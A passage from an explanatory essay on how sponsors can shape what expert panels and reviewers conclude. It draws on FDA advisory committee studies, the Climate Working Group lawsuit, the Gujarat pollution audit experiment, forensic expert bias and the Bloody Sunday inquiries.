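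The effect was by far the largest for members who served on advisory boards only for the drug's maker. Their odds of voting in its favor were 4.97 times those of members with no ties. If an untied member had a 50% chance of voting yes, a member with a financial interest only in the maker would have a chance of about 60%, and a member who advised only the maker about 83%. One such adviser on the 11-member panel described earlier would raise the chance of approval from 50% to about 58%. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that "not all ties are alike" and argued that a simple count of ties would exclude good members along with bad ones.

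Cooper and Riskind (2019), in *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts*, found that members with a conflict of interest by the FDA's own narrow measure were slightly more likely to vote for approval, but members with a conflict by a broader measure were significantly less likely to. Cooper and Riskind found stronger evidence that votes were driven by members' characteristics, such as their level of expertise, than by conflicts under either measure.

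### Why the studies disagree

Sorting the results by kind of tie makes them easier to compare. A ratio above 1 means members with the tie voted for the drug more often. Odds ratios usually look larger than ratios of probabilities, so the two are not directly comparable.

| Tie | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any company affected | Lurie and colleagues | Probability ratio 1.10 (95% interval 1.03 to 1.17) |
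| A competitor | Lurie and colleagues | Probability ratio 1.20 (1.12 to 1.28) |
| The drug's maker | Lurie and colleagues | Probability ratio 0.74 (0.39 to 1.39) |
| The drug's maker only | Pham-Kanter | Odds ratio 1.49 (p = 0.03) |
| The maker and its competitors | Pham-Kanter | Odds ratio 1.16 (p = 0.48) |
| Advisory board of the maker only | Pham-Kanter | Odds ratio 4.97 (p = 0.005) |
| FDA's narrow measure | Cooper and Riskind | Weakly positive |
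| Broader measure | Cooper and Riskind | Significantly negative |

Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in what the studies counted as a tie. A leading researcher who consults for six companies and a doctor who advises only the drug's maker both have a conflict, but the researcher can lose one client without much harm. Putting them in one category hides any effect of the doctor's tie. A broad measure may also pick out the most sought-after experts, who could be more demanding than their colleagues.

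The studies also differ in whether they measure individual votes or panel decisions. A conflict of interest can shift a member's vote without changing any panel's decision, particularly when many panel votes are unanimous, as 34 of the 76 in Lurie and colleagues' sample were. *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reports on another paper that found little practical effect on outcomes. That result is compatible with Pham-Kanter's finding about individuals.

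None of these studies can establish that the ties caused the votes. A company chooses its own advisers and has good reason to pick people who already believe in its drug, so the ratio of 4.97 may partly reflect support that existed before the company paid them. This matters more to someone alleging that the company bought the vote than to an official choosing a panel, who only needs to know that such a member is likely to vote yes.

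Members with ties also tend to have more expertise, so they may vote differently because they know more. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) addressed this with a statistical model of voting that estimates each member's skill separately from the bias associated with financial ties. Such a model still has to infer skill from votes, and usually nobody knows for certain which vote was right.

The FDA had also screened the members, so any ties the voting members had were ones it had judged tolerable or had not known about. The studies therefore show little about what worse conflicts would do. Votes also don't measure what a member contributes to the discussion, which the FDA considers each member's main impact. Randomly assigning experts with and without ties to meetings would remove many of these doubts, but no agency chooses its advisers that way.

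### What happened when Congress kept conflicted members out

Congress tightened the FDA's conflict-of-interest rules in 2007, which in effect excluded many experts with ties to industry. Cooper and Riskind found that the average expertise of committee members then fell sharply and that votes for approval became more common. If members with conflicts had been biasing committees toward approval, those votes should have become less common.

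One possible explanation is that the most expert members had been the hardest to satisfy, and the rule removed them along with their conflicts. That would fit the negative result for the broader measure. But the rule affected all committees, so a before-and-after comparison cannot easily rule out other causes, such as a run of better drugs. The fall in expertise is easier to attribute to the rule, because experts and people with conflicts come from a shared pool, and excluding one group would be expected to reduce the other.

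Strict rules can also make seats harder to fill. One member told McComas and colleagues that public disclosure exposed people to attacks from envious peers and might deter excellent candidates. Congress relaxed the rules again in 2012. Given Pham-Kanter's results, a rule aimed at people who work only for the company under review would probably remove most of the measurable bias and lose far less expertise than a general ban.

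The rules have mostly focused on the scientists. FDA committees also include a patient representative and a consumer representative, who speak for the public and can vote. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) looked up these representatives' outside activities for 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022. At 38% of the meetings, at least one representative was active in an advocacy group that received money from a drug company in the same year. At 11% of the meetings, the group had received money from the company whose drug was under review.

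These ties often went unmentioned at the meeting. Members must give the FDA a disclosure form, but only about 2% of it covers such ties, under the heading "Other Involvements". Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes, and a patient group may want a new drug approved whoever funds the group. Their figures do show that people in seats reserved for the public can have ties to industry money.

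### Balance and openness under the Federal Advisory Committee Act

The FDA's committees are part of a much larger system. In 2003, more than 200 expert committees gave scientific and technical advice to 18 federal agencies, at a cost of over $287 million. The main law governing them, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, generally applies when a federal agency seeks advice or recommendations by setting up or using a group that includes outsiders.

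The agency must file a charter stating the committee's purpose, announce meetings in advance, make the committee's records available and generally open meetings to the public. Compliance is fairly easy to check, for example by seeing whether a meeting had public notice.

The requirement for balance is much vaguer, because the Act does not specify which viewpoints a committee must include or how many members should represent each. It sets no standard of expertise either, and federal rules leave the choice of members to the agency's "sole discretion". McComas and colleagues describe how agencies use this freedom differently. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has included people from industry and environmental groups on its science board, whereas the FDA gives industry a nonvoting seat.

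How closely anyone checks a member for conflicts depends on the member's legal status. An expert appointed to give independent judgement usually becomes a "special government employee". A criminal law dating from 1948 bars these employees from working on matters that affect their own finances. Since 1989 agencies have been able to waive this ban for an advisory committee member if they certify that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential conflict. At the FDA the process could take as many as 11 steps.

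A "representative" member, by contrast, speaks for an outside group such as an industry or a trade union. The conflict law does not apply, because everyone expects the member to take that group's side. (The FDA's patient and consumer representatives are an exception despite their title, and file disclosures as the scientists do.)

Exempting representatives from conflict checks makes sense when the label "representative" is accurate, but the agency chooses the label. Suppose an agency wants a toxicologist who consults for a chemical company. The toxicologist would need a waiver to serve as a special government employee. If the agency instead appoints the same person as a representative of "the research community", there is no conflict check, and readers of the final report may still assume the toxicologist's opinion is disinterested.

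### The Climate Working Group

In spring 2025 the US Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, invited the researchers John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer to write a report on climate science. All five question prevailing climate science and policy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). The White House had recently dismissed more than 400 scientists who were preparing the next national climate assessment.

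From early on, the group's report was intended for use by the EPA, which was preparing to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding." That finding is the official conclusion that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare, and much of US climate regulation depends on it. In April 2025 a political appointee at the Energy Department emailed the members that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the finding. According to another email, the EPA would wait for their work and include it in its rulemaking. The emails became public through a lawsuit, and the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the plaintiffs, quoted them in *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026).

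The July 2025 report argued that warming caused by carbon dioxide might do less economic damage than people commonly believe, and that aggressive efforts to limit it could do more harm than good. The EPA's proposal to repeal the finding cited the report 22 times.

The five had agreed to take part on condition that no official would have editorial control, and their report says the department kept to this, which may well be true. Officials set the topic and pressed for speed, but they had little need to tell these five members what to conclude.

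A panel of the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reported on much the same question that September and concluded that the evidence of harm from greenhouse gases had grown stronger since 2009. The two groups had access to the same research but reached opposite conclusions within months of each other, as one would expect if membership matters a great deal. Their different procedures and deadlines may also have contributed, and the disagreement alone doesn't show which group was right. The case against the working group's report rests on its content, which more than 85 scientists criticised in a 459-page response. Career scientists at the Energy Department also criticised it, according to E&E News' *EPA yanks attacks on climate science from endangerment repeal*.

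The Energy Department argued in its defence that climate science is far from settled and that critics were trying to silence dissent. There is a reasonable case for commissioning a report from dissenters, especially if other official assessments rarely include them. But the Act requires balance within a committee, and the department had not published the report as one side of an argument.

Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August 2025, arguing that the group was an advisory committee that had met in secret and lacked balance. According to Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Secret Group That Wrote “Climate Science Report” is Not Exempt* (2025), the government told the court on 4 September that it had disbanded the group and that the case was therefore moot. The government also claimed an exemption for groups that meet only to exchange facts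 or information with an official.

The judge rejected the exemption on 17 September. In the *Order* (Young, 2025), he pointed out that the report recommended an approach to climate policy, and wrote that calling it a mere literature review "borders on sophistry". But he refused an emergency order to release the group's records, because the plaintiffs could still challenge the EPA's final decision later. *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* (Clark, 2025) reports that in December the government stopped contesting the claim that it had broken the Act, and the judge ordered it to hand over the records. They show that the group met in secret at least 18 times.

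In the latest ruling, on 30 January 2026, the judge declared that the group had not been exempt from the Act and that releasing the records had remedied the harm to the plaintiffs, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*. He dismissed the EPA from the case because there was no persuasive evidence that it had broken the Act. The Energy Department said it was pleased that he had not stopped it from using the report or keeping it online. Because the government had given up its defence, the court did not have to hear both sides and decide whether five researchers with similar views could count as a fairly balanced committee.

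The EPA repealed the endangerment finding anyway, on 12 February 2026. It relied on legal arguments instead of scientific ones, and said in a footnote that it would not rely on the working group or its report. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *The Legal Reasoning Behind the Endangerment Rescission* suggests that the court's decision and strong scientific opposition had probably made the report a legal liability.

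The same analysis describes the repeal as "largely unwanted by industry", which makes this a poor example of an industry capturing a panel. The government both sponsored the panel and wanted a particular answer from it. A government in that position can also replace an existing committee's members, as the US health secretary did with the national vaccine committee in 2025.

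## Does who pays the reviewers change what they report?

Companies choose which reviewers they pay, so voting records cannot establish whether the money changes a reviewer's conclusions. Researchers can get better evidence by randomly assigning reviewers to clients. Economists have done this with pollution auditors in India, and psychologists have done it with expert witnesses in the United States.

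### The Gujarat audit experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting factories to file a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays a private firm to do the audit. The firm's staff visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

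In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the audit system produced unreliable information, despite its strict formal safeguards. Audit teams need fresh certification every two years, no firm may audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who files false reports can lose the right to work. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while honest sampling and laboratory work at a textile plant, the most common kind, would have cost about 40,000, so at least some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

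In 2009 and 2010, the researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for 233 plants, chosen at random from all 473 around Ahmedabad and Surat that were subject to these private audits. The other 240 stayed under the existing system.

| | Ordinary system | Modified system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
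| Fee | Whatever the two sides agree | A flat 45,000 rupees in the first year; 35,000 to 52,500 in the second, depending on accuracy |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Unannounced back-checks of 20% of readings |

Engineering colleges did the back-checks and measured the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, typically about ten days after the auditor. These colleges never audited plants of this class, so they were not competing for the work. In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000. In the renewal formula given earlier, the modified system made an auditor's future income independent of the finding and raised the chance of exposure.

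The researchers also sent the colleges to some of the control plants, without warning the auditors, to learn how honest the ordinary system was. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulates (fine solid matter in chimney smoke), and that 73% were at between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found that 59% were above the limit and only 19% were in that range.

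A cluster of readings just below a limit can have other explanations. Plants may clean up only as much as the law requires, or a captured regulator may have set the limit at a level that most plants already met. In either case the back-checks would have found the same cluster, and they did not. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, perhaps because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a plausible number than to take a measurement.

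Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The modified system cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Auditors in the modified system still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, although back-checks found only 14% in that range.

The plants also polluted less. When the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the modified system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings typically spread around their average.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose, because the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, many of which remained above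 it.

This makes sense given how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest report was therefore dangerous mainly for plants far over the limit. The size of the average fall also depends on a few extremely dirty control plants. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers give good reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

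More frequent government inspections achieved less. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the same team's report to one of its funders, gives preliminary results from a parallel experiment that doubled inspections from about two to four a year. The extra inspections led to more citations but no statistically significant fall in pollution.

### The same auditors under two systems

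The modified system may simply have attracted more honest firms. The researchers invited every certified firm to take part and had more volunteers than they could use, but the volunteers may still have differed from the rest.

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself. A firm's readings at plants in the modified system were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance than its readings at ordinary plants. The gap across all firms was similar, at 15 points, so better auditors joining the modified system does not explain the result. These firms evidently knew how to report violations, and did so more often when the plant wasn't paying them.

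The comparison also makes it unlikely that higher fees worked by letting firms spend more on equipment or staff, since better equipment would have improved a firm's readings at both kinds of plant. It is less conclusive about accuracy measured directly against back-checks. Far fewer readings were available for that test, and the estimated improvement within firms, 0.15 standard deviations, was not statistically significant (p = 0.12).

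What the experiment cannot reveal is how much each part of the package contributed. Every plant in the modified system got random assignment, pooled funding and back-checks together, and the sample was too small to test them one by one. The researchers argue that the parts need each other:

- If a central pool pays but the plant still chooses, the plant will look for a lenient auditor.
- If back-checks are the only change, a reputation for leniency still wins business.
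- If fees rise and nobody checks, the auditor can pocket the difference and go on inventing numbers.

This is persuasive as economics, but the experiment did not test it. The best evidence on any single part of the modified system concerns the pay for accuracy, which started a year after the rest. Reported pollution at plants in the modified system had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the new pay began, with no similar change in the control group. But the researchers did not randomise the introduction of this pay, so anything else that affected only the modified system at that time could have caused the jump. A government that adopted only pooled funding would have no good grounds for expecting an 80% cut in false reports.

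### Experts who believed they had a side

An auditor who makes up a reading knows it is false, but reviewers can also favour whoever hired them without noticing. This bias is harder to detect because they sincerely believe what they report. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues, in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), looked for it among 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess offenders for courts.

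*Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment with experienced practitioners from several American states. Researchers offered them a two-day workshop on the tests used to evaluate sexually violent offenders. In exchange, the practitioners agreed to do paid consulting for a state agency that was supposedly reviewing a large batch of cases. They returned some weeks later, met a real attorney and scored the same four offenders' files on two standard measures of risk. The researchers had randomly assigned some to believe they were consulting for the prosecution and others for the defence.

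Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, though some experts showed no bias. The largest of several effects was d = 0.85, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of that size puts the average prosecution expert above about 80% of the defence experts.

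Earlier studies of real trials had already found that opposing experts gave the same offender different scores. *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (Murrie and Boccaccini, 2014) explains that lawyers might have caused that pattern just by hiring experts who already leaned their way. The experiment assigned experts to sides at random, so the gap between their scores must have arisen after they learned which side they were on.

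The bias probably arose without much deliberate dishonesty. In follow-up surveys, the experts knew that this kind of bias existed but often had a "blind spot" about their own. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, they did not recognize it even after the researchers sent them their scores to compare with the others'. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013) also interprets the bias as mainly unconscious, but notes that some participants may have knowingly acted as hired guns. The experts were doing a single job and had no established client to lose, but a few may have hoped the attorney would hire them again.

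The experiment had no group working for a neutral party, so it cannot show how far each side's experts moved from an impartial score. Perhaps only the prosecution's experts moved, or only the defence's.

If much of the bias is sincere, some of the remedies suggested by the renewal formula will not reduce it. The formula describes a reviewer who knows the truth and decides whether to report it. A reviewer who honestly believes the convenient answer is not deterred by guilt or the fear of being caught lying. Making renewal independent of the finding may still help, because reviewers would feel less as though they were working for a client. More direct remedies are to keep reviewers from learning who is paying, or to have someone else repeat the work.

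The Gujarat results suggest that reform can work even when bias is sincere. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, who held that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Yet changing the auditors' incentives in Gujarat removed most of the false reports. Those auditors were reading numbers off instruments, however, which leaves less room for self-deception than judging how dangerous a person is.

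### Reviews of passive smoking

Research on passive smoking shows a much larger difference associated with tobacco industry ties, but provides weaker evidence about what caused it. In *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles, which summarise existing research, published between 1980 and 1995. They tested whether the articles' conclusions varied with their quality, their authors' affiliations or other features. According to the BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions*, articles whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry were 88 times more likely to conclude that passive smoking was not harmful.

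The figure is a ratio of odds, which makes the difference sound larger than it is. If 10% of the reviews by authors without ties found no harm, a ratio of 88 would mean that about 91% of the reviews by authors with ties found none. That is still a very large difference between two groups summarising much the same research. Few of the 106 reviews followed a systematic method, so most authors had a lot of freedom to choose which studies to include and how to weigh them. Three quarters of the articles did not disclose who had funded them, so readers often had no warning.

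Even so, the ratio does not show that tobacco money changed anyone's mind, because tobacco companies, like the drug companies in the FDA studies, may have picked people who already agreed with them. If they had paid only such people, the ratio would have been infinite even if no author had changed a word. The experiments in Gujarat and with the forensic experts used random assignment, which rules out this explanation. They are therefore better evidence that an arrangement changes what reviewers report, although their effects look modest by comparison.

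The remedy depends on the explanation. If the authors were sceptics all along, separating their pay from their conclusions would do little, but limiting who can choose them might help a lot.

### The Independent Foreclosure Review

The largest recent case of companies hiring their own reviewers arose from the American housing crisis. Mortgage servicers collect the payments on home loans and handle foreclosures. In September 2010 allegations emerged that staff at several servicers had improperly signed or notarised foreclosure documents. Bank regulators, chiefly the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Reserve, issued orders that eventually covered 16 servicers, most of them large banks or their affiliates. Each had to hire an independent consultant to review its foreclosures from 2009 and 2010, identify the borrowers it had harmed and recommend compensation.

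Mortgage servicers proposed and paid the consultants who reviewed their foreclosures, and regulators had to approve each choice. According to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Improvement Needed in OCC's Oversight of Foreclosure Related Consent Orders* (2013), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) relied heavily on what consultants reported about their earlier work for the servicer when it checked their independence. In May 2012 the OCC removed one consultant, Allonhill, which had failed to report all its previous work for the bank under review. The OCC's rules barred consultants from reviewing their own foreclosure work but let them review companies they had served in other ways. The OCC defended this by saying that few firms had the staff and expertise for the job.

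More than four million borrowers were eligible for a review, and by December 2012 the consultants had over 800,000 loans to review. Some files ran to more than 2,000 pages, and a full review could take 50 hours. One consultant checked files against about 2,600 test questions, while another used 16,000.

The consultants had cost $1.7 billion by August 2012 and about $2 billion by November, but no borrower had yet received compensation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Foreclosure Review* (2014) that the consultants for the servicers that settled in January 2013 had finished reviewing only about 14% of their assigned files.

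The regulators then gave up on finding out who had been harmed. During 2013, 15 of the 16 servicers agreed to end their reviews and pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers, an average of just under $900. Payments ranged from a few hundred dollars to $125,000, depending on the borrower's category. American Banker's *Democrats Chide Regulators over Failed Independent Foreclosure Review* reports that more than half of the borrowers were to get $300. The servicers also promised $6 billion of help to prevent further foreclosures, such as easier loan terms. Most of the servicers GAO spoke to expected to meet this promise with what they were already doing.

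The cash total was not obviously too low. The consultants had found financial harm in 6.5% of the files they had completed, and the OCC used that rate to estimate that full reviews would have led to about $1.2 billion in compensation. Even if every servicer had had the highest error rate found at any of them, 23.9%, the estimate would have been $3.7 billion. GAO concluded that the settlement generally fell within a reasonable range. But these estimates depend on the consultants' error rates, so they are reliable only if the reviews were.

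### Did the banks' money soften the reviews?

Nobody can say with much confidence whether who pays the reviewers changes what they report. Error rates varied widely between mortgage servicers. At one, the consultant had completed 57% of the files and found harm in 23.9% of them, while at another the consultant had completed 22% and found harm in 0.6%. The first servicer may have treated its borrowers far worse, or its consultant may have been stricter. The consultants also started with different kinds of files, which may account for some of the gap. A second team could have tested these explanations by re-examining a random sample of files from each servicer. But the Treasury's inspector general found that by August 2012 the OCC had tested only a limited number of individual reviews and had no comprehensive process for doing so.

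GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013) blames the reviews' problems on the complexity of the task, vague guidance from the regulators and weak monitoring. The regulators wanted to find as many harmed borrowers as possible, but had no objective way to tell when a consultant had looked hard enough. Eight of the 14 original reviews planned their samples assuming there would be no errors, even though the regulators had ordered the reviews because they expected to find some, but this finding sounds worse than it is.

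Assuming no errors was consistent with the OCC's handbook on sampling and did not necessarily make a review lenient. It led to samples of about 100 loans per category, and under one such plan a single error was enough to trigger further work. Another consultant expected more errors and would do further work only after finding five. Suppose that this consultant sampled 370 loans, the larger of the sizes GAO describes, and that 1% of loans contained errors. The consultant that assumed no errors would have looked further about 63% of the time, and the other about 31%. Borrowers' chances depended on which company serviced their loan, but the choice of assumption is poor evidence that anyone was protecting a bank.

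The consultants' incentives were also mixed. They might want to please a bank that could hire them again, but finding errors could lead to further sampling, which meant more work and presumably more fees. About $2 billion was spent on reviews that were expected to yield $1.2 billion for borrowers, so the slowness and expense of the process may have been a bigger problem than leniency toward the banks.

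At an April 2013 hearing, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Outsourcing Accountability?* (2013), Senator Sherrod Brown said that one of the seven consulting firms had more than once received formal written notice to improve, and still had not fixed its deficiencies by the time of the settlement. Daniel Stipano, a senior lawyer at the OCC, would not name the firm. He argued that banks might become less open with examiners if the agency revealed what it learned from supervising them. That risk is real, but secrecy about a poor reviewer also does harm. An anonymous firm loses little when its work falls short, because other clients and the public cannot hold the failure against it.

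Stipano also defended the practice of making banks hire consultants. Small banks in particular often lack the expertise to correct their own mistakes, and he said that such reviews had led to hundreds of millions of dollars in restitution in other cases. He described the foreclosure review as far larger and more complicated than anything the agency normally asked of consultants. The case shows that a regulator can learn little from reviewers it neither chooses nor checks, but it does not establish that these reviewers were captured.

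### From repeated audits to single commissions

The Gujarat reforms relied on conditions that most commissions lack. Auditors there took readings that another team could repeat within days. There were also enough similar audit firms (42 in the first year) for the researchers to assign them at random. A commission that investigates why a bridge collapsed, or whether a war was lawful, reports once, on a question that no instrument reading can settle.

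Paying for accuracy is the hardest measure to apply to a commission, because nobody has the right answer to check its findings against. Pooled funding would be easy to arrange but may change little, because commission members usually receive the same fee whatever they conclude. It would make more difference with consultants and auditors, who depend on clients for their living. Members can be drawn by lot if many people are qualified. In a narrow field the list of candidates will be short, and whoever compiles it will have much of the influence the lottery was meant to remove. Duflo and colleagues also note that assignments longer than a year may be better when reviewers, such as financial auditors, need time to learn a client's books.

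Back-checks are promising because a second team can often repeat parts of a commission's work. It can reread a sample of documents, redo a calculation or rerun a safety test, including a test of an AI model. The foreclosure review was a one-off, but it would have suited back-checks well because it consisted of hundreds of thousands of similar decisions. Back-checks could have shown whether the consultants were reading the files in the same way, though they would not have settled what counted as fair compensation.

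The forensic experts' task was closer to a commission's, since they exercised professional judgement on a single occasion. But they were told which side they were on and had no colleagues to argue with. The effect is probably smaller for a commission member with no assigned side, but may be just as large for one nominated by an interested party.

Making a commission's findings more accurate would not necessarily change anyone's behaviour. The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up because the regulator was willing to cut off their electricity, whereas a commission usually reports to a sponsor that is free to ignore it.

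## How can the question, the framing and the choice of evidence settle a result in advance?

A sponsor can appoint honest reviewers, pay them a flat fee and still have a good idea of what they will report, because the sponsor usually writes the question and often controls the evidence. Every panel needs a limit on its subject, a standard of proof and a way to choose what to read, so a limit alone does not prove capture.

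### Four devices

The simplest way to settle a result in advance is to set narrow terms of reference. Suppose a bridge collapses two years after a ministry halved the number of inspections. A panel asked why the bridge fell will probably examine the ministry's decision, but a panel asked only whether the contractor carried out every scheduled inspection may accurately report that it did, without examining that decision. If the terms are published, readers can at least see what they leave out. The terms for the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, for example, leave out military uses. A sponsor can also choose both the topic and the members, as the US Energy Department did with its Climate Working Group.

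The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 70% chance that a chemical harms people, and treats a claim as proved only at 95%. If the panel has to decide whether anyone has proved the chemical harmful, its answer is no. If it has to decide whether the maker has proved the chemical safe, its answer is also no. Both answers are correct, but readers are more likely to think the chemical is safe if they see only the first.

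The 95% threshold also contains a judgement about costs. If a needless restriction costs R and a mistaken clearance costs C, restricting the chemical is the better choice when the probability of harm, p, satisfies

p > R/(R + C).

Requiring a panel to be 95% sure that a chemical is harmful before restricting it makes sense only if a needless restriction would be 19 times as bad as a mistaken clearance. If the two were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the panel should restrict the chemical if it is more likely than not to be harmful. Panel members may never notice that they have made this judgement, because the threshold was part of the question they were given.

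Rules about which evidence counts can also settle a result in advance. Suppose eight of 12 studies found harm. A panel that accepts only studies lasting at least five years may be left with four, only one of which found harm. The rule may be a good one, since longer studies can detect slower effects, but it deserves suspicion if the person who chose it already knew the results.

A company can influence a panel's findings before the panel meets by funding research on subjects other than the harm it may be causing. The panel can then read all the evidence honestly and still find little sign of harm.

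### Two inquiries into Bloody Sunday

On 30 January 1972, British soldiers shot dead 13 civilians and wounded about as many others during a civil rights march in Londonderry. Lord Widgery, the Lord Chief Justice of England, agreed the next day to lead an inquiry, and the government published his report that April. In 1998 Tony Blair's government set up a second inquiry, under the judge Lord Saville, which reported in 2010.

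The Widgery and Saville inquiries into Bloody Sunday had almost the same terms of reference but reached very different conclusions. Parliament asked for both to inquire into "the events on Sunday 30 January which led to loss of life". According to the Bloody Sunday Inquiry (2010), the only real difference was 12 words at the end of the second version, requiring Saville to take account of new information.

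| | Widgery Tribunal | Saville Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Members | One English judge | Three judges, from Britain, Canada and Australia |
| Oral witnesses | 114 | 922 |
| Time from announcement to report | 11 weeks | 12 years |
| The shooting | Soldiers came under fire first and mostly followed their standing orders | With one or two exceptions, soldiers did not aim at anyone who posed a serious threat |
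| The dead and wounded | Strong suspicion that some had handled weapons that afternoon | None posed a threat of causing death or serious injury |
| The soldiers' commanding officer | Did not exceed his orders | Disobeyed his orders |
| The march's organisers | Created the danger without which nobody would have died | Bore no responsibility for the deaths |

Since the terms barely changed, much depended on how each chair interpreted them. Widgery (1972), in *Report of the Tribunal appointed to inquire into the events on Sunday*, limited the inquiry to the streets where the shooting happened and to the period from the first violence to the last death. He later added the Army's orders and plans for the day. He did not investigate claims that soldiers had beaten people while arresting them, because he considered these outside his terms.

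The legal scholar Dermot Walsh pointed out that this reading excluded the politicians. His *The Bloody Sunday Tribunal of Inquiry*, a report for a trust that supported the families, says that Widgery refused to call members of the security committee that had decided, against the local police commander's advice, to stop the march. Yet Widgery's report included five paragraphs on rioting and sniping over the previous six months, a period outside his own time limit. Those paragraphs described the city largely as the Army saw it.

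Saville, Hoyt and Toohey (2010), in *Principal Conclusions and Overall Assessment of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry*, interpreted nearly the same wording to cover the months before the march and the people who were wounded. Lawyers for the families also argued that soldiers in Northern Ireland had come to believe they could shoot without consequences. The inquiry declined to express a view on this because testing the claim would have meant investigating every earlier disputed shooting in the same detail. This left out a question of great importance to the families, but the inquiry openly acknowledged the omission and gave a reason that readers can judge.

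### What the Prime Minister said to Widgery

Within two days of the shootings, Widgery met the Prime Minister, Edward Heath, and the Lord Chancellor, Lord Hailsham. Statewatch's *NI* quotes the minutes, which were secret until a human rights lawyer, Jane Winter, found them in the public archive in 1995. Heath stressed the need for speed and asked Widgery to remember that Britain was "fighting not only a military war but a propaganda war". Widgery said it would help to restrict the inquiry to the few minutes when the men were shot. Hailsham thought the main issue was whether the troops had fired indiscriminately into a crowd or deliberately at particular targets in self-defence.

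Heath told the Saville Inquiry three decades later that the propaganda war had "nothing to do with" how Widgery did his job, according to The Irish Times' *Heath denies influencing Widgery report*. He also said that anyone could put their points to an inquiry. But very few people could do so in private with the chair before it began. The Irish Times' *Heath 'sought to counter bad publicity' of Widgery* describes another document, which records Heath suggesting that the Army give evidence first to offset the bad impression that days of hostile testimony would make.

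The meeting's effect is harder to establish. According to the minutes, Widgery himself suggested the narrow scope. Heath's request for speed also had an innocent explanation. He told the House of Commons in 1998 that MPs had demanded a quick answer and that soldiers were being posted elsewhere (Hansard, 1998). The Irish Government's *Bloody Sunday and the Report of the Widgery Tribunal*, written to support the call for a second inquiry, complains that Widgery immediately accepted Heath's idea of not taking witness statements in advance. But according to Widgery's report, officials took statements from about twice as many people as testified.

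The inquiry's location is better evidence of influence. At the meeting, Widgery said the inquiry would have to sit in Londonderry so that people would not be inhibited from giving evidence. Heath suggested somewhere a little distance away, and the inquiry sat in Coleraine, about 30 miles from the city. In his report, Widgery gave security and convenience as the reasons. According to Walsh, an earlier draft shows that the security advice came from Army commanders, who were themselves under investigation. An inquiry into the violence of 1969, led by the judge Lord Scarman, had sat in Londonderry.

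### Choosing and weighing the evidence

Speed also limited what Widgery read. The Northern Ireland Civil Rights Association, which organised the march, collected hundreds of statements from local people. Widgery wrote that these reached him late in the inquiry and that he used them only where they contained something new. According to the Irish Government's account, which draws on a memo by the tribunal's secretary, William Smith, the statements arrived on 3 and 4 March, ten days before the Coleraine hearings ended. Staff picked out 15 for Widgery and strongly advised him to call some of the people who made them. Widgery replied that he would have to call all of them or none, and called none. He heard from seven of the wounded but thought it unnecessary to take evidence from those still in hospital.

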